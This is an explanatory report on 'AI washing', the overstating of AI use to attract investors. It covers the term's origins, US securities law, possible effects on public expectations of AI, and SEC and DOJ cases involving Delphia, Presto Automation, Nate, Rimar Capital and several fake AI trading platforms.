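# AI Washing in Retail Investment Promotion and Its Effect on Public Expectations of AI

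## What AI washing is and how investments are sold to the public

AI washing is the practice of overstating whether, how far or how well a company or product uses artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a software firm that relabels an old statistics package as "AI-powered" and an investment adviser that advertises a predictive model it never built. Companies make such claims to customers and business partners as well as to investors. Retail investors, the private people who invest their own money, are an easy audience because they can rarely inspect the product behind a share, a fund or a trading scheme. Besides the money these investors lose, a further concern is whether the marketing changes what the public believes about what AI can do, how quickly it is improving and how dangerous it might become. This effect can't be assumed, because an advertisement can be false about one firm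 without changing what readers believe about AI in general. It can also reach a public that underrates AI to begin with.

The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024), guidance from the staff of Canada's provincial and territorial regulators, defines AI washing as inaccurate, false, misleading or embellished claims that firms make to attract investors while interest in AI is high. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a study of Chinese listed companies, uses a narrower definition. It requires that the misrepresentation be deliberate and that the firm lack matching investment in AI research infrastructure or staff. This excludes executives who exaggerate out of ignorance and firms that spend heavily on AI but oversell the results. The Canadian definition includes both, so counts of AI washing depend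 a good deal on the definition used.

In 2026 journalists also began to use the phrase for employers who blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. This usage has little to do with selling shares, although investors may welcome an announcement that AI has replaced staff.

### Where the term comes from

"AI washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", a term the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s after staying at a hotel that asked guests to reuse towels for ecological reasons but had no real environmental strategy. The research firm Gartner (2017) used "AI washing" in the subheading of a press release about software vendors on 18 July 2017, and compared the practice with greenwashing. Axios' *Many firms are "AI washing" claims of intelligent products* brought the phrase and the comparison to a wider readership. The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, therefore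 cannot have coined the phrase in 2019, as popular accounts claim.

The 2019 origin story seems to rest on little evidence. Quantum Zeitgeist's *What is AI washing?*, an online article that repeats it, gives neither a title nor a link for the AI Now report. In *AI Now 2019 Report*, the institute's main publication that year, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) describe their subject as the resistance of tenants, students and workers to harmful uses of AI, rather than marketing. It is also uncertain whether Gartner's analysts invented the phrase, because the quotation marks they put round it would suit a borrowed expression as well as a new one.

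The audience for these claims has changed since 2017, when Gartner worried about corporate software buyers. More than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or said they used AI, and buyers could not tell them apart. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) described the risk to venture capitalists. Engineer.ai had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design, but human developers overseas were secretly making the apps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, brought the term into retail investing in March 2024, when it penalised two investment advisers. One was Delphia, which claimed to have an AI model that picked investments using clients' spending and social media data. The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Settles Charges with Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations* reports that the SEC found the model did not exist.

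*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) argues that greenwashing and AI washing both exploit the fact that outsiders cannot easily verify environmental or technical claims. With AI, people also disagree about what the term covers. In 2017, Gartner reserved it for systems that change their behaviour without explicit programming. The Canadian definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This arguably includes the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which were large sets of rules written by hand. Axios also found such systems labelled as AI. A company that sells one as AI is AI washing by Gartner's definition but may be telling the truth by the Canadian one. This is presumably why the Canadian Securities Administrators expect a company that claims extensive use of AI to state what it means by the term.

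### Five claims that readers confuse

Promoters make at least five different claims under the heading of AI, and each would fail for a different reason.

| Claim | What would show it to be false | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses AI | The product runs on simple statistics, fixed rules or human labour | The company |
| The AI does work that people do | Staff do the work, or much of it, behind the scenes | The company, with an implication about the technology |
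| The AI is the firm's own | A supplier built it and the firm rents it | The company |
| The AI beats the market | Returns after fees fall short of a market index | The company if it concerns one product, the technology if it concerns AI in general |
| AI will create enormous wealth | Later events, provided the forecast has a date and a measure | The technology |

A claim about the company concerns what a particular firm has or uses, while a claim about the technology concerns what AI in general can do, will do or will be worth. Only the second kind is directly about what to expect from AI.

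Claims about a company can still imply something about the technology. Suppose a firm advertises an AI assistant that takes telephone orders with no human help. A reader who believes the advertisement will also conclude that AI can take telephone orders. If the firm turns out to have staff taking the orders, its claim is false, but the reader's conclusion may still be true, since another firm's system may be able to take orders unaided. The exposure of a fraud is thus poor evidence about the state of AI, and someone who treats it as good evidence can end up more mistaken about AI than when they believed the advertisement.

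Whether a company owns its AI system matters almost entirely because it affects the value of the company's shares. A company that rents a supplier's model may give its customers an excellent product and still have nothing that a competitor could not also rent. For this reason, the Canadian guidance says companies should disclose whether a system was developed in-house or by a third party. An investor who believes a false claim of ownership can lose a lot of money without being misled about what AI can do.

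Claims about beating the market can be about one product or about AI in general. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, issued the alert *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud* jointly with the SEC's investor education office and the state and provincial regulators. The alert gives two sample slogans. "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!" is about one product, while "Use AI to Pick Guaranteed Stock Winners!" makes a similar claim about AI in general. Someone who believed the first slogan and found it false would have reason to distrust the seller, but someone who believed the second would have a wrong idea about AI and would keep it after changing sellers.

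Research on AI washing has mostly covered claims about companies. Elsayed's typology lists six kinds, including fictitious AI (a rules-based workflow labeled as AI), overstated autonomy (a service promoted as fully automated that still relies on people) and ethics pledges with no controls behind them. All six concern a firm's own products or conduct. The forecast that AI will make its early backers rich does not fit the typology because it does not misstate anything a company has, though it bears most directly on public expectations of AI.

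### The channels

Listed companies make claims about AI in annual reports, offering documents, press releases and investor presentations. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* reports that the number of companies listed in mainland China that mentioned AI in quarterly earnings communications rose by more than 380% between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025. The paper attributes part of the rise to exaggeration, because the actual use of AI cannot plausibly have grown so fast. The count alone does not support that conclusion, since a company that has just begun to use AI seriously will also have just begun to mention it, and a mention need not be false or even favourable.

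Official filings are the most formal channel and probably the one that small investors read least. Companies also promote themselves directly to the public. *General Disclosure Deficiencies*, a commentary by the law firm AHBL, describes a November 2024 notice in which Canadian regulators reported AI washing in issuers' promotional activities. In guidance the following month, the regulators warned that a company's social media posts about AI can trigger securities reporting duties even when the company did not write them for investors.

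Investment advisers and funds advertise on their own websites and in messages to clients, usually with claims about how they choose investments. Newsletter publishers make their money from subscriptions, which they can sell by telling a story about AI as a whole and naming the recommended share only to subscribers. Paid articles look like financial journalism, but a company or one of its shareholders has bought the space.

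Anyone can promote investments on social media. *SEC Takes Aim at AI Washing*, published by The Daily Upside, reports that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, pointed to the hundreds of financial influencers on YouTube and on Reddit forums such as Wall Street Bets. The joint alert of 25 January 2024, published by NASAA (2024), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, explains how false claims about a company's AI can be used in a pump and dump. Promoters who already own shares spread favorable but false news about the company through advertisements, fake news coverage or social media. As other investors buy, the price rises. The promoters then sell, the price falls, and the remaining holders lose most of their money. The scheme works best with the smallest companies, because the public has little other information to check the claims against.

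Some sellers have no company behind them. NASAA's *Sorry, Your Adviser May Be a Fake*, an advisory of September 2026, describes online advertisements for "proprietary" or "guaranteed" AI trading systems that lead to sham platforms. Victims pay in, usually in cryptocurrency, and are shown invented profits that persuade them to send more. Yonkers Times' *Attorney General James Warns New Yorkers of Investment Scams on Meta Platforms* reprints a warning from the New York Attorney General, accompanied by an advertisement that invited readers to profit with a "ChatGPT bot". Victims are often then drawn into private group chats. Coinspeaker's *SEC Targets $14M AI Crypto Trading Chat Scams* covers charges against sham crypto platforms, which accompanied an SEC staff warning about such chats. In these chats, fraud rings use deepfaked "gurus" and scripted comments to imitate a community of expert traders.

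These warnings mix scams that use AI with scams that make false claims about it. Only the second kind is AI washing, so selling a nonexistent trading robot counts, but using AI to clone a celebrity's voice does not. Totals for "AI investment scams" that include both will overstate how many people have encountered a false claim about AI, and neither FINRA nor NASAA offers figures on how many people saw such claims or believed them.

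### What US law forbids

The broadest prohibition is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes it unlawful, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, to employ a scheme to defraud, to make an untrue statement of a material fact, to omit a material fact whose absence makes other statements misleading, or to engage in a course of business that operates as a fraud. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits similar conduct but applies only to sellers. Section 17(a)(2) forbids obtaining money through an untrue statement or misleading omission of material fact.

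Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a)(2) differ on what state of mind must be proved. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). In 1974 and 1975, two brokers told prospective buyers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care franchise company, would start selling a new small car within six weeks, though it had no plans to make one. The company's lawyer twice told their supervisor about the false claims, but he did almost nothing. The Court held that to get an injunction under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud (lower courts also accept recklessness). Under Section 17(a)(2), negligence is enough. An executive who repeats an engineer's exaggerations about the company's AI without checking them may therefore be liable to the SEC under Section 17(a)(2) but not under Rule 10b-5. Private investors must prove intent or recklessness to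 recover damages under Rule 10b-5, and as of 1980 the Court had not decided whether they could sue under Section 17(a).

Investment advisers registered with the SEC must follow a stricter rule, the Marketing Rule, which merged the SEC's older rules on advertising and paid solicitation. It forbids untrue statements. It also forbids an adviser to state a material fact without a reasonable basis for believing it could substantiate the fact if the SEC asked, as the law firm Troutman (2021) explained when the rule was new. The SEC therefore doesn't have to prove that a claim is false. It could act against the other adviser in the March 2024 cases because the firm had called itself the "first regulated AI financial adviser" and could not produce documents to support the description.

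All of these provisions require the misstatement to be material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if reasonable shareholders would be substantially likely to think it mattered to their decision. Courts also disregard puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to treat as a statement of fact. "We are at the forefront of AI" is likely to count as puffery, but "our model reads your bank records and picks your shares" is a claim that can be checked. Canadian regulatory staff allow less vagueness, at least in principle, and say a company that claims to use AI "extensively" should be able to justify the word.

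The legal standards on materiality and puffery push enforcement toward claims about companies. A firm's claim to own an AI model is true or false when the firm makes it, whereas the claim that AI will create enormous wealth is a prediction. US law also gives a company's forecasts further protection when they come with specific cautions. Newsletter publishers, who are the most likely to make such predictions to small investors, largely fall outside the rules for investment advisers. Proven violations will therefore mostly involve false claims about companies, regardless of how many false claims about the technology the public hears.

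### Expectation error and four possible effects

Expectation error can help test whether promotion distorts the public's view of AI. It is the gap between what people believe AI can do and what it measurably can do, or between what they expect it to do by a given date and what it has done by then. It is calculated as E = B − A, where B is the believed level of performance and A is the measured level. If people think AI can complete 50% of a fixed set of office tasks and it completes 30% in tests, the error is +20 percentage points, an overestimate. If AI then improves to 70% while people still believe 50%, the error becomes −20 points, an underestimate.

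Promotion changes only B, so a campaign that raises beliefs will increase the error where the public overrates AI and reduce it where the public underrates AI. Showing that advertisements raise expectations would therefore not by itself show that they make people more wrong. Some beliefs also have no expectation error under this definition. "AI will change everything" has none because it specifies no date or measure. The belief that a particular company will profit from AI may be badly mistaken, but it has no expectation error because the mistake is about the company rather than AI.

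There are four effects that promotion might have.

Share promotion may inflate public expectations of what AI can do and how soon. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that technical development, media coverage, public perception and regulation influence one another in a cycle, so an overestimate that enters at one point can spread to the others, including to government. She is writing about hype in general, especially in the research community, and her argument leaves open whether share promotion is large enough to affect the cycle.

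*Discounting* occurs when people who have met false claims stop believing true ones. Axios warned in 2017 that exaggeration might put companies off AI, and in 2019 that inflated expectations would undermine public trust and cause a backlash. Elsayed also expects trust to fall when firms' claims prove false. These predictions come from journalists and a conceptual paper, and are not based on measurements. In the 2019 warning, discounting follows inflated expectations, so a study could find either one depending on when it was done.

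In *redirection*, a promotion changes people's beliefs about who will profit from AI but not their beliefs about AI itself. For example, a reader who already expects great things from AI is wrongly persuaded that a certain tiny company is the way to invest in it. This could ruin the reader financially without making their expectations of AI any more or less accurate.

The promotion may have *no effect* on public expectations of AI, either because readers ignore it or because they already have so much information about AI, from the news and from using it, that an advertisement adds nothing.

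To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure three beliefs at once.

| Effect | Belief about what AI can do | Trust in accurate reports about AI | Belief about which firms will profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Rises | Holds or rises | May shift |
| Discounting | Holds or falls | Falls | May fall for all AI firms |
| Redirection | Unchanged | Unchanged | Shifts toward the promoted firm |
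| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A randomised experiment is the natural way to test for these effects. It would show some participants a real promotion and others a neutral text, then ask all of them to estimate AI's performance on tasks with known results, judge some true reports about AI, and value the promoted company. The sample would need to be large, because a small study that detected nothing would not rule out any of the four effects. The analysis would also need to separate trusting readers from suspicious ones, because inflation in the first group and discounting in the second could cancel out in the average.

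Other kinds of evidence can narrow the possible explanations but can't settle which is right. The text of promotions shows which claims people could have seen. If nearly all of those claims are about companies, any inflation must come from what readers infer about AI themselves. Enforcement files can establish that a statement was false and reached investors, but they rarely record what those investors thought about AI. Share prices respond to both redirection and inflation. A jump in the promoted share while other AI shares stay level suggests redirection, but only weakly, because a tiny company's price is moved by a few traders who may not resemble the public.

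Surveys can measure expectation error directly if they ask about abilities that someone has tested. But a single survey cannot show whether people expect more of AI because they read AI stock promotions, or read the promotions because they already expected a lot. Interviewing the same people before and after they start reading promotions would show this better, provided the interviewers also recorded what else those people had seen and used in between.

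## Case files: what firms said their AI did and what investigators found

Investigators can compel a company to hand over emails, usage data and bank records, so enforcement files describe false AI claims in more detail than an outside researcher could. Their reliability depends on the kind of document. In a settled order, the SEC publishes its findings without a judge having heard the firm's side. The firm agrees to the order to end the case, usually without admitting or denying the findings. A civil complaint or criminal indictment contains allegations that the government has yet to prove. Most of the cases below rest on one of these documents alone.

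### Delphia and Global Predictions

Delphia, the Toronto firm that the SEC penalised in March 2024, ran a robo-adviser, a service in which an algorithm invests clients' money. From 2019 it claimed that its AI learned from clients' pooled data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have this capability.

Delphia kept claiming that its algorithm used client data after admitting that this was untrue. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024), SEC examiners asked about the data, and in July 2021 Delphia conceded that it had never used any and had no algorithm that could. It corrected its official brochure the next month. But in 2021 and 2022 it still told new clients by email that their data was helping to train the algorithm, and it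 repeated the claim in a press release in November 2022. The SEC attributed this to weak controls, since Delphia had no social media policy and no clear procedure for approving advertisements. Disorganisation may therefore explain the later statements just as well as deceit.

Delphia's chief executive, Andrew Peek, conceded on the company's chat server that some marketing sentences had wrongly suggested the firm was using customer data (Brownell, 2024, *SEC's AI washing charges 'a marketing stunt'*). But he said the firm was "absolutely running state-of-the-art machine learning models" to forecast the finances of hundreds of companies. He added that he was not denying the SEC's allegations, which the settlement forbade him to do. If Peek is right, Delphia used AI, but not the AI it advertised. This is compatible with the SEC's finding, which concerns the capabilities Delphia claimed and not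 every model the firm ran.

Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* reports that in September 2023 Delphia managed $7 million in 29,000 individual accounts, an average of about $240 each, and another $180 million in five pooled funds. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000, or less than $8 per individual account. It had closed its investing business in December 2023, while the SEC was still investigating.

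Global Predictions, a San Francisco adviser that also served retail clients online, advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Its clients could talk to an AI chatbot about their portfolios. Mayer Brown explains that the chatbot relayed investment recommendations but did not generate them, and Financial Planning reports that the recommendations came from conventional algorithms. Clients could easily have thought that the chatbot generated the advice.

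The SEC objected to more than the AI claims. Global Predictions advertised more than $6 billion of assets on its platform but reported to the SEC that it managed none. It offered a tax-saving service that did not exist, and published testimonials from a close relative and two business contacts of its chief executive without disclosing the connections. The firm paid $175,000. Both advisers accepted a censure and an order to stop, without admitting or denying the findings.

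*Financial Planning* treated the case as a sign that AI was still far from ready for use in financial planning, but the SEC had examined only what these two firms advertised and did.

### Presto Automation: 95% of what?

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that takes drive-through orders. In September 2022 the company went public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business. Nearly all of Presto's revenue had come from tablets that let diners pay at the table, but before the merger it played these down and presented itself as a growing AI company. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled order of 14 January 2025, covers Presto's statements to investors between November 2021 and May 2023.

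Presto's filings referred to "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology", but until September 2022 every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition that a supplier, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Presto did not start developing its own until early 2022. One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC did not think this was enough to tell investors how heavily Presto depended on it. Employees of an investment bank who had studied a later filing still had to ask whether Presto could keep serving its largest customer if Hi Auto left.

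In September 2022, Presto began installing units that ran on its own technology, and it claimed in five registration statements that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. In the original version, a worker in the Philippines, India or elsewhere entered every order. Software converted the customer's speech to text for the worker to read and, once the order was entered, read the confirmation aloud to the customer. In June 2023, Presto began a pilot of a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders until at least December.

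Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. It counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, and left out any help from workers overseas. Most people would take the figure to mean that the machine handled more than 95% of orders without help.

Suppose 100 customers order through the original version, overseas workers enter all 100 orders, and restaurant staff have to step in on five. On Presto's definition, the non-intervention rate is (100 − 5)/100 = 95%. If any human help counts as intervention, the rate is (100 − 100)/100 = 0%. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that, even on its own definition, the average across all restaurants using its technology was 85%, and only certain locations reached 95%.

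| Out of 100 orders | Entered by overseas workers | Restaurant staff step in | "Non-intervention" rate | Completed with no human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, at the advertised rate | 100 | 5 | 95% | 0 |
| Original version, at the average rate disclosed later | 100 | 15 | 85% | 0 |
| Pilot version, June to December 2023 | About 70 | No separate figure | No separate figure | At most 30 |

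The last cell is a maximum because restaurant staff may have intervened in some of the 30 orders in which the overseas workers did not.

The calculation applies only to units with Presto's own technology. Presto also reported rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, where the units used Hi Auto's system. The SEC objected that Presto had taken those rates from the supplier without checking them and had not told investors whose technology achieved them, but it did not find the rates false.

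Presto's executives knew that its system relied on people. In January 2022, one wrote to another that "with HITL [humans in the loop], accuracy is not a major concern". That October, a senior executive warned colleagues against quoting an "automation rate" to customers because it implied no supervision, "which isn't true". In January 2023, another executive objected that Presto was reporting more than 95% accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That slightly exaggerated the problem, since software was transcribing customers' speech. Presto corrected the record between October and December 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

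Despite these messages, the SEC charged Presto under Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence, rather than with intentional fraud. It also charged the company with violating the rules on company reports and internal disclosure controls. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid no penalty, and the only sanction was an order not to break the same rules again. The SEC considered the company's financial condition, its cooperation and the corrections it had made when accepting the settlement. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares in August 2024.

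It is hard to tell how many retail investors relied on the claims. Presto's merger partner raised about $55.5 million from institutions and accredited investors, who are mostly wealthy individuals and organisations legally allowed to buy unregistered securities. Accredited investors put in another $9.5 million in May 2023. But the shares also traded on Nasdaq from September 2022, so anyone with a brokerage account could buy them relying on the same filings. The SEC gives no figure for these buyers.

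### Nate and Albert Saniger

The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 9 April 2025, alleges that the shopping app Nate promised to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. It alleges that the founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI chose the size, filled in the payment and shipping details and confirmed the order, when contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, did this by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

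In February 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%" and that it was above 99% on the websites that mattered most to the company's customers. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders manually at the time. In June 2021, as a larger funding round closed, an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

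Saniger's exact words may matter at a trial. He gave the figure for "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the whole world. A defence lawyer could argue that he was describing how well one component would perform, not how many orders the app completed without human help. But the investor had asked specifically about human involvement, so the answer would still be misleading if the SEC's account of the orders is right.

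The complaint also describes staged demonstrations, in which engineers allegedly stood by to make sure purchases went through while prospective investors tried the app. Saniger also allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' later orders promptly. Testing the product, a sensible precaution, would therefore have made an investor more convinced that it worked.

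Nate did have an AI project. According to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. Prosecutors allege that the technology could never consistently complete purchases and that he hid this even from most employees by restricting access to the internal dashboard and calling the automation rate a trade secret. In autumn 2021, engineers built simpler bots that completed some orders. Saniger had previously told investors that such bots crashed whenever a shop changed its website.

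Nate raised over $42 million, about $8 million in early 2020 and $34 million in 2021. The SEC describes investors that include venture capital funds, and there is no sign of a public offering. After the news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, the company failed to complete its next funding round and shut down in January 2023. Investors lost nearly all their money, although Saniger had sold $3 million of his own shares.

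The SEC charged Saniger under Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5, and is seeking penalties, repayment of his gains and a ban on running public companies. In the criminal case, he faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's client alert from mid-2026, reports that he waived extradition from Spain and was free on a $250,000 bond. The criminal court had scheduled a pretrial motions deadline for September 2026 and a status conference for 5 November. The civil case, with an initial conference due in June, was moving more slowly because the SEC had to serve the papers in Spain.

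Quinn Emanuel calls Saniger's the first AI-disclosure case to proceed toward trial rather than settle. The SEC had earlier sued Ilit Raz, founder of the hiring start-up Joonko, in June 2024. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* describes that suit as the agency's first AI-washing case filed for litigation. Both descriptions can be correct, because a case filed for litigation may never reach a jury. In *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*, the Department of Justice alleges that Raz obtained $27 million by misrepresenting central aspects of the business.

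Settlements leave it unclear how much exaggeration about AI the law allows. A verdict on Saniger would help clarify this, because a court would have to decide whether an ambiguous percentage is fraud.

### Trading systems that allegedly did not exist

Presto and Nate both had a working service, even if people did much of the work, but some sellers of automated trading had no working service.

Rimar Capital, a California investment adviser, said it had an AI-driven platform for trading shares, crypto assets and other products. In a settled order, *In the Matter of Rimar Capital USA, Inc* (2024), the SEC found that Rimar had no trading application while it was raising money and never had a platform for shares or crypto. The engineers and data-processing systems in its presentations apparently belonged to separate overseas companies, in which Rimar had no stake.

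Rimar also presented the overseas companies' results as its own. It claimed to manage $16 million to $20 million when, for most of the fundraising, it managed less than $2 million. It advertised compound growth of 46% a year since 2015, although its advisory business began only in May 2020. An investor who looked up when the firm was founded could have noticed that discrepancy without understanding AI.

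The company's owner, Itai Liptz, and a board member, Clifford Boro, raised $3.725 million from 45 investors, an average of about $83,000 each. They approached people through their own connections and a members-only investment group. At least 20 of the investors also became advisory clients, attracted partly by an offer of half-price fees.

The SEC found that Liptz knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were, so it charged him with fraud under Rule 10b-5. Boro had relied on Liptz for the facts, and the SEC found only that he should have checked them, so it charged him under Section 17(a)(2). Liptz paid a $250,000 penalty and accepted an industry bar, with the right to reapply after five years. Boro paid $60,000. In April 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2026) approved a plan to return this $310,000 to investors according to their losses, which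 is about 8% of what they had invested.

Praetorian Group International (PGI) reached far more people, with more than 90,000 investors worldwide. In April 2025, the US government alleged that the company had marketed an "AI-powered" platform for trading crypto and foreign currency that did not exist (Nisli, 2026). Its founder, Ramil Palafox, sold "membership" packages in 2020 and 2021. In February 2026, a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for wire fraud and money laundering. The IRS's *Praetorian Group International CEO sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2026) describes a false claim of bitcoin trading and promised returns of 0.5% to 3% a day. An SEC official had also listed the supposed AI platform alongside Palafox's false claims of crypto expertise. AI was one of several attractions, and nobody knows how many investors would have stayed away without it.

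Nathan Fuller's sales pitch relied more heavily on AI. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 28 May, alleges that Fuller, a Texan trading as Privvy Investments, raised about $12.3 million from some 150 people by telling them that AI bots would buy crypto on one platform and sell it for slightly more on another. His website promised that "with AI bots and a neural net, your profitable returns are limitless". The SEC alleges that the bots' code, to the extent that it worked at all, contained no AI. Fuller allegedly spent only about $380,000, or 3% of the money, on crypto, and did so without using the bots. He allegedly used about $5.5 million to pay other investors and at least $6.2 million for himself, including about $1 million for a house. When investors could not withdraw their money, he allegedly had ChatGPT write a letter from an invented auditing company.

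On 29 September 2026, the SEC sued two more supposed trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that Cryptoaiml is alleged to have taken about $12.5 million from more than 300 US retail investors between August 2024 and March 2025. Its operators allegedly ran WhatsApp groups in which they impersonated real finance professionals, including the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. They promoted AI trading signals with a "98% accuracy rate" and told favoured members that the firm would bear up to 90% of their risk.

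Investors who opened accounts saw their balances grow, but no trading took place. Some had sold employee stock options to take part. Those who tried to withdraw were told that their accounts were "frozen" and that they had to pay more to unlock them. Cryptoaiml had also filed a notice of a securities offering with the SEC, listing an executive who does not appear to exist. It then told investors that the SEC had certified it, although filing such a notice brings no approval.

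TSAI Pro allegedly rented out bots "programmed with artificial intelligence" to trade for its customers. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that customers lost more than $2.5 million and that, according to the SEC, no trading happened on this platform either. The agency has not named any individuals in either lawsuit, and most of the money has gone overseas, so a judgment may recover little. In December 2025, the SEC (2025) made similar allegations against three platforms and four investment clubs, one of them called AI Wealth, which it said took more than $14 million from retail investors.

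### AI companies accused of inflating something else

Several cases that law firms and reporters classify as AI fraud are mainly about revenue, customers or accounts. Of these, the case of Kubient, an advertising technology company, comes closest to AI washing. Kubient sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect bots viewing advertisements. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that Kubient claimed in its initial public offering documents that KAI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, although the company had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to one year and one day. Prosecutors called the crime an accounting fraud scheme, so his plea should not be read as a full confession to the allegations about KAI.

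GenesisAI, a Miami start-up, planned an online marketplace for AI products. Between 2019 and 2024, it raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, an average of about $1,300 each, through crowdfunding and another type of offering open to the general public. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleged that the company's revenue projections, which reached $250 million for 2024, had no reasonable basis. The marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The company also advertised a waiting list of customers that did not exist. The SEC alleged negligence rather than intent, and GenesisAI and its founder settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations. The founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and to give up $50,000 plus interest.

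GenesisAI's alleged misstatements concerned whether customers would buy AI through its website, so the case fits redirection better than inflation. It may not be AI washing under a strict definition, because the SEC did not allege that the company exaggerated how well any AI model worked.

The iLearningEngines case is further from AI washing. The company marketed itself as an AI-driven education business and went public through a SPAC. In August 2024, a short seller, an investor who profits when a share falls, claimed that most of the company's revenue did not exist. The shares fell by 54%, CFO Dive reports, and the company later filed for bankruptcy. On 17 April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a ten-count indictment of its former chief executive and former finance chief. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives*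 (2026) notes that the alleged misconduct was conventional accounting and securities fraud. AI may well have made the reported growth more believable, but the charges could be correct even if the company's software worked as advertised.

### The claims compared

This section groups the cases by the five kinds of claim promoters make about AI. Several cases appear more than once because the firm made more than one kind of claim.

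| Claim | Cases | What investigators found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses AI | Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar (findings); PGI, Privvy, Cryptoaiml, TSAI (allegations) | No use of the advertised data, conventional algorithms, or no trading system |
| The AI does work that people do | Presto (findings); Nate (allegations) | Overseas workers did all or most of it |
| The AI is the firm's own | Presto, Rimar (findings) | A supplier or unrelated companies owned it |
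| The AI beats the market | Privvy, Cryptoaiml (allegations) | Profits were invented |
| AI will create enormous wealth | None | None |

The last row is empty largely because of what the law covers. The closest case is GenesisAI, where the disputed forecasts were about one company's revenue.

Presto and Nate made the strongest claims about the technology, implying that AI could take drive-through orders unaided in 2022 and shop on almost any website in 2020. But these claims appeared mainly in filings and pitches to professional investors, although Nate also advertised its app to shoppers. The cases known to have reached thousands of small investors were those of PGI, Delphia and GenesisAI. Those firms mainly sold a return, a novel use of personal data or a stake in a marketplace, and a reader could believe their claims without forming a precise view of what AI can do.

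Presto's case best shows how much a case file can establish, because it includes the advertised rate, the definition behind it and the number of orders that people entered. Anyone can use these to calculate the gap between the claim and the facts, which is 95 percentage points. This gap is not an expectation error, because it concerns one product rather than AI in general.

The files do not show how common such gaps are. SEC examiners found Delphia's claims because they could inspect it as a registered adviser, and Mayer Brown reports that the agency questioned other advisers about AI from late 2023. A journalist exposed Nate, and a short seller drew attention to iLearningEngines. Firms that escape such scrutiny may never face a case, and investigators do not publish a file on every company whose claims turn out to be true. The most flagrant cases are also the easiest to prove, so a company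 that describes a mediocre model as excellent is much less likely to appear in an SEC order than one with no model at all, even if that kind of exaggeration is more common.

The case files also appear long after the claims begin. Delphia began making its claims in August 2019, and the SEC acted four and a half years later. Nate, PGI, Presto and Privvy had all started promoting their systems before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Many of the claims therefore date from a period when few people had used a chatbot, and the cases provide little evidence of how investors who use AI every day would react to similar ones.

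Investigators gather evidence of what people believed mostly to prove that a statement was material, and they tend to ask professionals. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had understood the "non-intervention" rate to exclude any human help, and learned otherwise only from the November 2023 disclosure. The employee who tested Nate's app thought it worked. Both were mistaken about a product, and the SEC had no reason to ask whether they had also changed their minds about AI. It did not record the views of Delphia's 29,000 account holders.

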